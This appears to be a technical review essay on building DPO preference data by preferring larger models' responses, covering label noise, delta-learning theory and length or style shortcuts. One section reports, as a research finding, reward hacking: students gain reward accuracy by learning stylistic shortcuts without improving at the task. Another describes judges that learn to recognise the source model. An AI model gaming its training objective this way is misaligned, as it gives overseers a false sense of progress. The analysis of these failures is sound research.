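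The equation for the gap relates these columns. For a typical search pair, it gives 0.2 × (2 × 0.87 − 1), or about 15 points, and for a typical reasoning pair, 0.2 × (2 × 0.67 − 1), or about 7. All seven rows fit to within 0.02 points because the equation is true by definition, but it still explains why agreement is higher on search. The share of separable pairs is about the same for both tasks, while the gap is about twice as wide on search. If ties counted as half, agreement for the Qwen3 pairs would drop to 57.5% on search and 53.4% on reasoning.

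The small number of separable pairs also fits Wang's finding. The two Qwen3 models scored 78.5% and 68.4% on the GSM8K benchmark. If the models' errors were independent, about 40% of pairs would be separable, twice the share that Sun and colleagues found.

The search figures may be somewhat too high, because Sun and colleagues removed badly formatted answers from the chosen side but kept them on the rejected side. This can't explain the result for Search-R1, which lost only 3 of its 8,000 questions and reached 88.2%. It could matter for Llama, which lost 879. If the 1B model had been right on a tenth of those questions and the 3B model wrong on all of them, agreement would have been about 83% instead of 89.1%. Part of the larger models' advantage on search may also come from following the required format rather than finding better information.

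Agreement was a poor predictor of how useful the pairs were for training. Llama had the highest agreement on search and the smallest gain, while DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest agreement of all and the largest gain. The accuracy gap was a better predictor, since ranking the pairs by gap within each task gives the same order as ranking them by gain. Seven pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the model families also differ in other ways.

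### What an answer key misses

Around four in five pairs in this audit were ties, but the two answers in a tie may still differ in quality. One search question asked for the county where the politician Larkin I. Smith was born. A model answered "Mississippi", which is the right state but not a county. Exact matching gives that answer the same score as one naming the wrong country. If a larger model answered "Mississippi" and a smaller model named the wrong country, the size rule would be right, but the audit would record a tie.

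Sun and colleagues say that both answers were usually wrong in the pairs they couldn't separate. That is plausible for the search questions, which were hard for all of these models, but hard to reconcile with the math results. If Qwen3 4B was right on 78.5% of the training questions, as it was on the benchmark, both models would have been right on about 65% of pairs and both wrong on only about 15%. For both models to be wrong in most of the ties, the 4B model would have to be right on fewer than about 53% of the questions. A possible explanation is that exact matching rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. In that case, some of the apparent reversals would be formatting problems too.

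An answer key also gives full credit for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. If a question asks for the cost of two pens at $2 each, adding the two numbers and multiplying them both give $4, but adding gives the wrong answer for three pens. If the smaller model added and the larger one multiplied, the audit would again record a tie. If the larger model used the right method but made a mistake at the end, the audit would record a reversed label, even though the larger model's response might be the better one to learn from.

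### Wrong labels in judged datasets

Judged datasets contain many doubtful labels as well. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a separate reward model to score both responses in every pair from five public datasets. In four of them (the Tülu 3 data, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and a mixture called ORPO), the chosen response got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. A second reward model led to similar conclusions.

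The fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, had fewer such conflicts. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that flaws in code, such as a syntax error or a missing feature, are easier to spot. In HelpSteer, by contrast, most score differences were close to zero, and the researchers think many of its labels may be arbitrary choices between nearly identical responses.

The judge's 70–80% and the size rule's 80.5% come from different checkers and different responses, so they don't show that the size rule is at least as accurate as a judge. A wide gap between two generators also makes any labeling method look better. And the reward model makes mistakes, so some of the 20–30% of labels it contradicts are probably correct.

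Djuhera and colleagues then built a dataset of 190,000 pairs, 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data. They kept only pairs where the reward model agreed with the label, and also selected for prompt quality and type of task. Training on this dataset raised a Llama 3.1 8B model's average over 14 benchmarks to 56.0, compared with 54.0 for the full Tülu 3 data. The gain doesn't prove that the discarded labels were wrong, because the new dataset also drew on other sources and had a different mix of tasks, and none of the filters was enough by itself. The full Tülu 3 data, including its disputed labels, had raised the same model from 50.1 to 54.0, the best result of the five original datasets.

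## Why training can work when many labels are wrong

A mislabeled pair pushes a model the wrong way, but training adds up the pushes from many thousands of pairs. Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs so alike that the model can't tell them apart, with 73 labeled correctly and 27 reversed. The average reward-model loss is lowest when the model gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, which means scoring it about one point higher than the other. If all 100 labels were correct, that gap would keep growing during training. The wrong labels make the model less confident, but it still ranks the better response first.

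Averaging only works if the errors are scattered. If the 27 reversed labels all belong to one recognisable kind of prompt, the model can learn the wrong order for that kind and the right order for everything else. Averaging also doesn't explain why a student can outperform the model that wrote its chosen responses.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues state their hypothesis in terms of a utility μ(x, y), which measures how good response y is as an answer to prompt x, by whatever standard the developer cares about. They propose that for a model M there exist natural preference pairs, with μ(x, chosen) > μ(x, rejected), that meet two conditions:

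1. The utility of the chosen response is no higher than M's current capability, so SFT on it makes M worse or at best doesn't help.
2. Preference training on the pair improves M beyond the utility of the chosen response.

The first condition rules out ordinary copying from a better model. Both conditions hold in the earlier grade-school math result, where Tülu-3-8B-SFT overtook the Llama model that wrote its chosen responses.

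The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so a few clear examples are enough to support it. They don't show that every pair with a positive gap will help. The definition also assumes that the chosen response is better, but under the size rule this is true only on average.

### Three headings over two

Geng and colleagues first tested the idea with a utility they could count, the number of bold section headings in a response. They had Llama 3.2 3B Instruct answer prompts with an exact number of headings, and a program checked the count. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

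| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings lowered its heading count, because it normally writes more than three. Training it with DPO to prefer those same responses over ones with two headings raised the count to 81.1. Reversing the labels had the opposite effect, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost none, so the change came from the difference within each pair, not from DPO itself.

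In one answer about a tour route, the count rose from 5 to 89 because the model put nearly every word in bold, including "the" and "must". This is a huge success by the chosen definition of utility, but anyone reading the output would disagree. The pairs favored more headings, and nothing in them indicated when to stop. If the larger of two generators uses slightly more bold text, a student could exaggerate that habit in the same way, even though it has nothing to do with quality.

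### A proof for a simple classifier

The heading pairs contained no wrong labels. Geng and colleagues proved a theorem about training on pairs with wrong labels, using logistic regression, a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly.

Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. A model is also a list of d numbers, θ, which can be pictured as an arrow in d-dimensional space. It answers 1 if the inner product of θ and x is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. The correct answers come from applying the same rule with a true arrow θ\*. Only the direction of an arrow affects its answers, and a model's error rate is the angle between θ and θ\* divided by 180 degrees. A model 36 degrees from θ\* is therefore right 80% of the time.

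The setup has a student θ₀, a stronger teacher θc and a weaker teacher θr. Both teachers answer every input, and the stronger teacher's answer is always the chosen one, even where it is wrong. This is the size rule in miniature. The student then trains on a simplified preference loss:

loss = −( log p(chosen answer) − log p(rejected answer) )

The effect of one pair is easy to follow:

1. If the teachers give the same answer, the two terms cancel and the student doesn't change.
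2. If the stronger teacher answers 1 and the weaker one answers 0, the update adds a small multiple of x to the student.
3. If they answer the other way round, the update subtracts it.

Averaged over all inputs, the update points along

v = θc/‖θc‖ − θr/‖θr‖

where dividing by the length ‖θ‖ gives both teachers an arrow of length one. In words, the student moves toward the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one. Write αc, αr and α₀ for the cosines of the angles that the two teachers and the student make with the truth. The part of v that points toward the truth is αc − αr, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better, however bad both are. This average already includes the wrong labels.

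The rest of v points sideways and comes from the teachers' mistakes. Moving sideways can make the student worse, so Geng and colleagues derive a condition for the useful part to win:

κ = (αc − αr)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ × overlap > 0

The first term, the useful signal, is the gap between the teachers multiplied by the student's room for improvement. The overlap is the inner product of the student's sideways part and v's. It is large when the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own error, in which case training makes that error worse. If κ is positive and d is large enough, a training run of suitable length improves the student with high probability.

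### A student at 80% with teachers at 70% and 60%

Geng and colleagues give an example in which the student is better than both teachers. The accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% correspond to angles of 36, 54 and 72 degrees, with cosines of 0.809, 0.588 and 0.309. The condition becomes:

κ = (0.588 − 0.309)(1 − 0.809²) − 0.809 × overlap = 0.096 − 0.809 × overlap

The student can therefore improve as long as the overlap is below about 0.119. In a space with many dimensions, two random arrows are almost always close to perpendicular, so the overlap is usually near zero. The paper's formula shows that at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs with these accuracies meet the condition when the space has more than about 1,600 dimensions. That threshold is cautious, since estimating the spread of the overlap directly lowers it to about 65 dimensions.

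If the teachers' errors in this example are unrelated, the teachers disagree on 44% of inputs, and the stronger one is right on only 61% of those. So a student that is right 80% of the time can learn from labels that are wrong on 39% of the pairs that affect it.

Even with the best possible stopping point, though, the student in this example improves only from 80.0% to 80.2%. Training about twice as long removes the gain, and training indefinitely leaves the student at 57%, below both teachers, because the sideways part of v dominates. This is why Geng and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" in the length of training.

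The result is better when the teachers share mistakes, because these cancel when one arrow is subtracted from the other and also reduce the number of reversed labels. The table varies only how much the teachers' errors have in common. The teachers stay at 70% and 60%, and the student's errors stay unrelated to theirs.

| Inputs on which the teachers differ | Labels correct on those | Student's best accuracy |
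|---|---|---|
| 44% | 61% | 80.2% |
| 17% | 80% | 81.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 87.4% |

The student can improve despite wrong labels, but they severely limit how much. Two models from the same family probably share many mistakes, which may be one reason the size rule works best within a family. A classifier like this can't explain the size of the gains in language models, where the student's grade-school math score rose by more than five points. The theorem only supports the conclusion that the labels can push the student in the right direction on average.

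### When the student shares the errors

The result depends on the teachers' errors being nearly unrelated to the student's. Geng and colleagues ensure this by drawing the teachers at random from all possible models with the given accuracies. Real language models are far from random draws, since they learn from much the same web text and sometimes from each other's outputs. If the teachers' errors are correlated with the student's, it doesn't help that an 8-billion-parameter model has far more than 1,600 dimensions.

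In the example, shared errors make the condition easier to meet if both teachers' errors resemble the student's to the same degree, because the subtraction removes the common part. They become a problem when the student's errors resemble the stronger teacher's more closely than the weaker teacher's. If the weaker teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, a correlation of 0.25 between the student's errors and the stronger teacher's is enough to cancel the useful signal.

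SmolLM3 could be such a case, because Qwen3 32B wrote some of its SFT examples and later the chosen responses. SmolLM3 may therefore have learned some of the larger model's mistakes before preference training began. How much this matters depends on whether the 0.6-billion-parameter model that wrote the rejected responses makes the same mistakes.

Related theory also treats shared error as the main problem. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) summarises work in which a strong student model trained by a single weak supervisor inherits the supervisor's errors in the directions the two share and reduces them elsewhere. It also cites evidence that both the supervisor's accuracy and how well it complements the student matter. Curci and colleagues extend the theorem's notion of noise to include fixed habits of the two generators, which more data doesn't average out.

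The theorem's simplified loss weights every pair equally. DPO does not, which could help or hurt. Its updates shrink as the chosen response's margin over the rejected one grows, which limits overshooting. But it also gives extra weight to mislabeled pairs that the model already orders correctly.

If unrelated errors limit the gain, combining several teacher pairs should help, because the useful parts all point toward the truth while the errors partly cancel. With four independent pairs like those in the example, the student's best gain rises from 0.2 points to about 0.75.

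Sun and colleagues tried something similar with language models. They trained a separate set of small weight changes on the data from each pair of models, then aligned and merged the sets. For Qwen3 8B, merging three sets trained on reasoning data gave an average gain of 6.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the best single set. Merging four sets trained on search data gave 7.3 points, compared with 3.0. But training on data from all the pairs together did worse than training on the best single pair, and training on the pairs one after another left the student below its starting point. In the logistic-regression model, mixing the data would work as well as merging, so cancelling errors can't be the whole explanation.

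### Twenty-one pairs of Qwen models

In the theorem, the student's gain depends on the gap between the teachers. Geng and colleagues checked this by making a dataset from every pair of the seven Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model in each pair supplied the chosen responses. They used the same 100,000 prompts for all 21 datasets, trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset, and averaged its scores over eleven benchmarks. To measure the gaps, they had GPT-4o rate 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5.

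The student's score rose as the average gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 dataset fit the same trend, even though it came from many models and a judge. Both that dataset and the 3B-over-1.5B pairs have gaps larger than 0.55 points, which helps explain why they gave such similar results.

The 1.5B-over-0.5B pairs helped less than their gap would suggest. The 1.5B model was the only chosen model much weaker than the student, so chosen responses seem to need a minimum quality too. But when Geng and colleagues compared the best dataset for each chosen model, they found little further improvement once the chosen model was as good as the student. This levelling off is more convincing because the comparison favoured larger models, with six datasets to choose from for the 72B model and only one for the 1.5B model.

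SFT on the chosen responses, by contrast, helped only when the model that wrote them was stronger than the student, and the gain kept growing with that model's strength. But even SFT on the 72B model's responses helped less than DPO with the 3B model's responses as the chosen ones. The student had already been through SFT on high-quality data, so more SFT may have had little to add.

Two datasets made the student worse than it was before training. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model, and the rejected ones came from the 32B or the 14B model. During training, the student became less likely to produce either response. This can happen because DPO's loss depends only on how the probability of the chosen response changes relative to that of the rejected one. If the chosen response becomes half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable, the loss still falls, and the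 lost probability goes to other responses that may be worse than both.

Geng and colleagues suggest that this does the most damage when both responses are much better than what the student can write, because training then suppresses good behavior. That is plausible, but the 32B-over-14B pairs also came from two models much better than the student, and training on them did not lower the student's score below its starting point. The paper leaves open what a gap needs besides size to be useful.

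### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached a different conclusion with the same student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They scored UltraFeedback responses with a reward model and built four datasets, which combined better or worse chosen responses with a wide or narrow gap between chosen and rejected responses. Higher scores are better, even when negative.

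| Chosen responses and gap | Average chosen score | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Better, wide | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 81.2 |
| Better, narrow | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 80.8 |
| Worse, wide | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 80.5 |
| Worse, narrow | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 78.0 |

Improving the chosen responses raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 8.7 points when the gap between chosen and rejected responses was wide, and by 7.1 when it was narrow. Widening the gap raised scores by 4.6 points with the better chosen responses and 3.0 with the worse ones. These last two figures overstate the gap's effect, because the wide-gap datasets also had somewhat better chosen responses. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones, widening the gap added just 1.4 and 0.8 points.

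They also derive a formula for where DPO would end up with a perfectly flexible model and independently drawn responses:

new probability ∝ old probability × (chosen share / rejected share)^(1/β)

The chosen share is how often a response appears among the chosen responses to a prompt, and the rejected share is how often it appears among the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that the chosen responses limit how good the student can become. They point to the case where the rejected responses come from the student and β is 1. The old probability and the rejected share then cancel, so the student ends up copying the chosen responses.

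With other rejected responses, the same formula lets the student become more accurate than the chosen responses. Suppose the student answers a prompt correctly 80% of the time and the chosen responses are right 70% of the time. If the rejected responses come from the student itself, the student's accuracy falls to 70%. If they come from a weaker model that is right 60% of the time, it rises to 86%. The first result fits the claim that the quality of the chosen responses is a ceiling, and the second is an example of delta learning.

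The formula also distinguishes the two kinds of reversed label. The shares already include a weaker model's lucky answers, so these only narrow the difference. A stable reversal makes the student worse. For example, if the supposedly stronger model is right 30% of the time on some prompt and the weaker one 60%, the student drops from 80% to 53% on that prompt.

Real models don't follow such formulas closely. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO can't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data, but their proof treats every response separately, while a language model uses the same parameters to produce all of them. The heading experiment is a clear exception to the theorem, since the model learned to write 81 headings from examples with two and three.

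The two studies are harder to compare than their conclusions suggest, because one measured gaps with GPT-4o on a 5-point scale and the other with a reward model whose scores run from about −24 to 21. There is no way to tell whether even the narrow gaps of Pan and colleagues were past the 0.55 mark. If they were, both studies found that making the gap wider than necessary does little.

A wider gap also has a different effect in each study. Pan and colleagues ranked the responses by score before pairing them, so few labels in their main datasets could be wrong by that measure. Under the size rule, a wider gap also reduces the number of reversed labels, a benefit that a dataset sorted by score doesn't get.

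The choice of benchmark also matters. Pan and colleagues base their comparison on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues average eleven benchmarks. On GSM8K, improving the chosen responses added only 0.7 points when the gap was wide and 2.8 when it was narrow. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same didn't help there.

Studies still disagree about whether improving the chosen responses keeps helping once they are better than the student's own. Geng and colleagues found that the benefit levels off at about that point. Pan and colleagues found steady improvement, but they don't report how the student's own answers score with their reward model. Their weaker chosen responses may have been worse than the student's own, and the findings of both studies suggest that improvement helps in that range. Scoring the student's answers with the same reward model would do much to settle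 the question.

The practical advice for using the size rule is fairly similar either way. The chosen model should be at least about as good as the student, and the rejected model should be clearly worse. Using a stronger chosen model may improve chat answers, but making the rejected responses even worse is unlikely to help much.

### Which differences in reasoning matter

An average gap doesn't show what the student learns from a pair. Lee and colleagues studied this with long mathematical solutions, using NVIDIA's Nemotron-8B as the student. They first confirmed that delta learning works in this setting. They paired solutions from two models in the s1 family of reasoning models and always labeled the 7-billion-parameter model's solution as preferred over the 3-billion-parameter model's, without checking the answers. Training on these pairs helped the student about as much as training on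 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions by the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, while SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made the student worse.

They then tested whether the chosen solutions were useful because their answers were correct. They paired Nemotron-4B's solutions to 3,500 problems in every combination of correct and incorrect answers. The student scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised the score most, to 73.0%, and training it to prefer some incorrect solutions to others raised it least, to 71.9%. The score rose even when the student was trained to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones.

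Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, apart from the final answer. This is another reason not to rely on an answer key to measure how harmful wrong labels are.

But since reversed labels can also produce a gain, some of the improvement could come from training on this kind of text, whichever solution is preferred. Pairs with randomly assigned labels would be a useful control. Reversing the labels doesn't always help, however. It lowered the student's score in the earlier experiment with Llama 8B and 3B.

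To look beyond the final answer, they had GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rate solutions from 1 to 5 in five respects:

- whether the solution uses the facts given in the problem
- whether the overall plan makes sense
- whether each step follows from the last
- whether the calculations are right
- how much of the text is relevant

When the s1 3-billion model supplied all the rejected solutions, using a stronger model for the chosen ones widened the gap between them in every respect. The gap in whether each step follows from the last grew from 0.96 with the s1 7-billion model to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B. The student's mathematics scores barely changed, but its science and programming scores kept rising. Lee and colleagues attribute these gains to the wider gap. Since the rejected model never changed, better chosen solutions would explain the gains equally well, and Pan and colleagues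 would presumably interpret them that way.

Finally, they selected the pairs with the largest differences in each respect, using solutions from the s1 models with 32 billion and 3 billion parameters. Training on only 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2 points on easier mathematics, 2.3 on harder mathematics and 0.8 on science. Choosing pairs by whether each step follows from the last gave the most consistent results.

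On the harder problems, training on the selections of 5,000 pairs gave scores within 0.65 points of the full set's 60%. The full set includes the near-ties and any pairs in which the judge preferred the smaller model's solution. If those pairs had seriously harmed training, removing them should have clearly improved the score. In this dataset, training on them seems mostly to have wasted computation.

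## Verbose strong models and other marks of the generator

Scattered wrong labels mostly weaken the training signal, but consistent differences in style between the two generators can bias it. If the larger model writes longer answers than the smaller one, length predicts the label throughout the dataset, and a student can learn to write longer answers instead of better ones, even when every label is correct.

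### Why more data doesn't help

Random labeling errors average out over a large dataset, but a shortcut doesn't. If bullet points predict the label 75% of the time, increasing the sample from 100 pairs to 10,000 makes the estimate more precise but leaves the figure at 75%. A model trained on the larger sample therefore learns more reliably to prefer bullet points.

Under the size rule, a shortcut can match the labels better than judging quality does. If the larger model's response is better on 80% of pairs, a student that judges quality perfectly will agree with 80% of the labels, while a student that recognises which model wrote each response will agree with all of them. On the remaining 20%, the training loss favours recognising the source.

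### How well one feature predicts the label

Curci and colleagues' formula for a single feature follows from counting three cases. Suppose the chosen generator uses bullet points in a fraction p of its responses and the rejected generator in a fraction q. Someone who knows only which responses have bullet points guesses that the response with them is the chosen one.

| Which response has bullet points | Share of pairs | Guess |
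|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | p(1 − q) | Right |
| Only the rejected one | q(1 − p) | Wrong |
| Both or neither | pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) | Coin toss |

Adding the first share to half of the last gives

accuracy = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q)

If the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of responses and the smaller one in 40%, guessing that responses with bullet points come from the larger model and those without come from the smaller one is right 75% of the time. Only the size of the difference matters, because the guess can be reversed if the smaller model uses bullet points more.

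Curci and colleagues assume that the two responses are independent, but the result holds without this assumption. The share of pairs where only the chosen response has the feature, minus the share where only the rejected response has it, is always p − q.

An average over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut. Suppose half the prompts are mathematics and half are chat. The larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its chat answers, while the smaller model uses them in 20% and 80%. Both models use them in half of all answers, so bullet points seem unrelated to the label. But within each kind of prompt, they predict the label 80% of the time. A student is given the prompt, so it can learn to favor bullet points in mathematics and avoid them in chat.

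Weak clues are also more accurate in combination. A feature that appears in 60% of one model's responses and 40% of the other's gives 60% accuracy in telling which model wrote which response in a pair. Ten such features, if independent, together give 81%. A developer who checks a dataset for one obvious habit at a time could therefore miss most of the problem.

### What a larger pool of generators changes

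When the generators vary from pair to pair, the accuracy of a feature depends on the average difference between the chosen and rejected sides:

accuracy = ½ + ½ |average of (p − q)|

If the larger model uses bullet points more often in one model family and less often by the same amount in another, the differences cancel in a dataset split evenly between the families, and the accuracy falls to 50%.

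Pooling model families doesn't average out habits that go along with strength. If stronger models write longer answers in every family, the length difference remains however many families are added. Pooling also doesn't help if each kind of prompt has its own fixed pair of generators, since the student can then learn a separate shortcut for each kind. Finally, the winner must be chosen only for its quality, because a judge that favors long answers brings the length bias back.

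Even when the differences cancel out, a student might still identify a model's family from other features of its outputs and apply the shortcut that works for that family. This would be harder to learn than a single rule about bullet points, and that added difficulty is probably the main practical benefit of a pool.

### Length in five pairs of models

To measure these biases, Curci and colleagues started from the judged preference data for OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3. They kept the prompts, had five pairs of models write new responses, and labeled those by model size. They trained several students on each version of the data. The last column of the table averages the change in score over seven benchmarks and four students: Qwen2 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen1.5 4B and Mistral 7B.

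| Chosen over rejected | Chosen response longer | Median difference (characters) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool with judge | 55.3% | 64 | 2.54 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81.5% | 524 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87.0% | 723 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 47.7% | 0 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 43.8% | −8 | 0.95 |

In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, always picking the longer response would reproduce more than 80% of the labels. For the first Qwen3 pair, the match is about as close as the 80.5% agreement between the size rule and GPT-4o in Geng and colleagues' best dataset. In the OLMo 2 pairs, length barely predicts the label.

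Length explains at most part of the poor results. The pair with the largest gain has no bias towards long answers, which is consistent with length being a cause. But the Gemma pair has the strongest length bias and still did slightly better than OLMo 2 7B over 1B, which has none. Even the best pair gave well under half the gain of the judged data.

### Style without length

Curci and colleagues next looked for other clues in two of the datasets, including an OLMo 2 pair with little length bias. For each response to grade-school mathematics questions from GSM8K, they recorded eleven features, such as bold text, numbered lists, a box around the answer, or the row of hash marks that GSM8K uses before a final answer. They then tested whether a simple classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses using these features alone.

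The classifier reached an AUROC of 83% on one dataset and 100% on the other. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 50%. For a single yes-or-no feature, AUROC equals the accuracy in the formula above, so a feature that appeared 66 percentage points more often in one model's responses would give 83%. At 100%, the classifier separates the two models' responses perfectly without using any of the mathematics in them.

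One objection is that some of these markers belong to the expected answer format. Curci and colleagues reply that a format the task requires should appear in both responses and would then carry no information. But a weaker model may forget a required marker more often, in which case the marker both helps identify which model wrote the response and makes the response better. Counting features can't separate these two effects, and mathematics answers may have more of these markers than most other kinds of text.

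### Training that looks too successful

In DPO, reward accuracy is the share of pairs on which training has raised the probability of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one. Curci and colleagues found that it was higher on the single pairs than on the judged data, by about 27% when averaged over students, generator pairs and learning rates. Yet the students trained on the single pairs improved less on benchmarks.

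Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a model gets better at the training objective without getting better at the task. They argue that because both settings use the same prompts, the extra accuracy must come from something other than quality. But the difference in quality between paired responses can still vary between the settings. Judged pools contain many near-ties with almost arbitrary labels, which no student can learn to order reliably. Some of the 27% may therefore reflect easier pairs.

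Easier pairs alone should have helped the students, though, and the benchmark scores don't show that. A shortcut is more plausible because it explains both the high reward accuracy and the low scores, but this is still an inference. A direct test would remove the stylistic differences and train again, which Curci and colleagues consider impractical for a large dataset in which every kind of prompt has its own clues.

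### What a judge learns from such pairs

A judge or reward model trained on pairs from two fixed generators can also learn to recognise the larger model instead of learning which answer is better. This may do more damage than it does in a chat model, which can still write good answers in the larger model's style.

The closest evidence comes from the emotion descriptions in *Style over Substance*. Knowing only which systems wrote the two texts predicted people's preferences better than length did, with scores of 65.5 and 56.1. Trained judges were least reliable when the source was misleading, that is, on pairs where people had preferred the text from the system that usually loses. They sided with the usual winner on 63–80% of these pairs and scored only 20 to 42, where random guessing gives about 50.

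Those judges had seen such exceptions in training because people had labeled the data. Under the size rule, the larger model always wins, so a judge would see no exceptions. It could learn to rely on the source even more, although nobody has run this comparison directly.

An ordinary test can miss the problem if its pairs come from the same two generators and are labelled by the same rule, because a judge that only recognises the source then gets a perfect score. Human labels don't fully solve this. On the generated-video benchmarks examined in *IsoVRBench*, a predictor that knew only the source of each clip was more accurate than VideoReward, the reward model with the best average in that study. On one of the benchmarks, one generator won 80.9% of its comparisons and another won only 16.8%, so recognising the generator helps a lot in predicting the label.

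Text benchmarks have similar weaknesses. *UNMASK* (2026), a method that searches for surface features that predict labels, found several in RewardBench 2. In the Focus section, nine of the ten strongest features concerned properties like length and formatting rather than particular words, and they mostly marked the rejected response. A judge that favours long, heavily formatted answers would probably do badly there. In the section that tests precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features predicted the label, but the method may have missed clues it could not express.

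A more useful test would use pairs in which the smaller model's answer is known to be right and the larger model's wrong. Any dataset with an answer key contains such pairs. A judge that still prefers the larger model's answers on them has learned about which model wrote the answer, regardless of its scores on other tests.

### Why two studies disagree

Geng and colleagues found that response pairs from two small models trained a student as well as judged data did. Curci and colleagues found that data from a single pair of models did clearly worse. They first compared judged data with data that preferred Qwen3 4B's responses over Qwen3 0.6B's. The judged data did better for all six students, and the Qwen3 data left three of them worse than before training. They then trained the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B, the student the judged dataset was made for. The judged data raised its average over four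 benchmarks by 4.80 points, while data from five single model pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 7B and 8B models after SFT | Seven models from 1B to 8B, mostly finished chat models |
| Pairs used in training | 100,000 to 264,806 | 128,000 |
| Pairs per update | 32 | 128 |
| Loss | Length-normalised DPO | Length-normalised DPO |
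| Responses cut off at the length limit | Kept | Removed |
| Length of chosen responses | Shorter on average | Longer in three of five pairs |

The loss can't explain the disagreement, since both studies used the same variant of DPO. The amount of data doesn't look like the cause either. Geng and colleagues usually got slightly better results from part of their dataset than from all of it, so 128,000 pairs should have been enough.

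The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may explain a little of the difference. Curci and colleagues first tried rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ and often got the best results at the lowest, which suggests that the best rate could be lower still. They added lower rates for later runs, but the first comparison and some of the others used the original range. Geng and colleagues went down to 5 × 10⁻⁸. Single pairs still did badly when Curci and colleagues extended the range, so the learning rate can account for only part of the difference. Geng and colleagues also reported the best of five random seeds for their main result, while Curci and colleagues chose their settings on separate validation data, which inflates scores less.

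#### Length in the two studies

In two datasets from Geng and colleagues, the larger model wrote shorter responses on average. In their best dataset, the chosen responses, which came from the larger model, averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. The difference was much larger in the dataset from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B, at 777 against 1,318. Geng and colleagues think the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

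These averages don't rule out a length shortcut. Suppose the chosen response is 100 tokens longer in nine pairs out of ten, and in the tenth the smaller model's rejected response is 2,000 tokens longer. The rejected responses are then longer by 110 tokens on average, but picking the longer response still gives the right label 90% of the time. Geng and colleagues don't report how often the chosen response was longer, so that rate can't be compared directly with the 81.7% and 87.0%.

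How each study handled these runaway responses may also matter. Geng and colleagues kept them, and learning to avoid endless repetition is a real improvement. The responses also gave the student examples in which longer wasn't better. Curci and colleagues removed every response that hit the 2,048-token limit, to avoid a bias from cut-off text. This was sensible, but it may have removed a useful contrast and a counterweight to the length bias. No experiment has tested this explanation.

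#### The strength of the rejected model

The two studies may differ more in their students than in their data. In Geng and colleagues' best recipe, the rejected model scored 66.2% on GSM8K, below the student's 76.0%. In three of Curci and colleagues' five pairs, the rejected model was stronger than the students at this kind of mathematics. OLMo 2 1B Instruct scored 67.5% and Gemma 2 9B scored 79.5%, while no student scored above 60.5%. Training on these pairs pushes a student away from answers that are often better than its own. Geng and colleagues suspected a similar effect in the two datasets that made their student worse.

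Two of the pairs take their rejected responses from OLMo 2 1B Instruct, which is the OLMo 2 student after further training. The student in effect learns to avoid the answers of its own improved version. These two pairs lowered the student's average by 0.44 and 0.88 points, while the two Qwen3 pairs raised it by 0.46 and 0.67 despite their strong length bias. This fits the explanation, but OLMo 2 1B Instruct was worse than most students at coding, so it wasn't too strong in every respect.

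*Olmo 3* also treats responses from Qwen3 32B as preferred over those from Qwen3 0.6B, without reasoning traces. Its 7-billion-parameter student gained 5.7 points over nine benchmarks, slightly more than with judged pairs. The students of Curci and colleagues gained almost nothing from the same two generators. The prompts and benchmarks differ, but the generators' stylistic biases should be largely the same in both projects, so they can't decide the outcome alone. The student and the training settings seem to determine how much harm these biases do.

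### Limiting the difference in length

*Olmo 3* reports the length problem in both kinds of preference data it used. In a fifth of the pairs from the size rule, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the pairs labeled by GPT-4.1, the difference was at least 538 tokens, so using a judge hardly reduced the bias.

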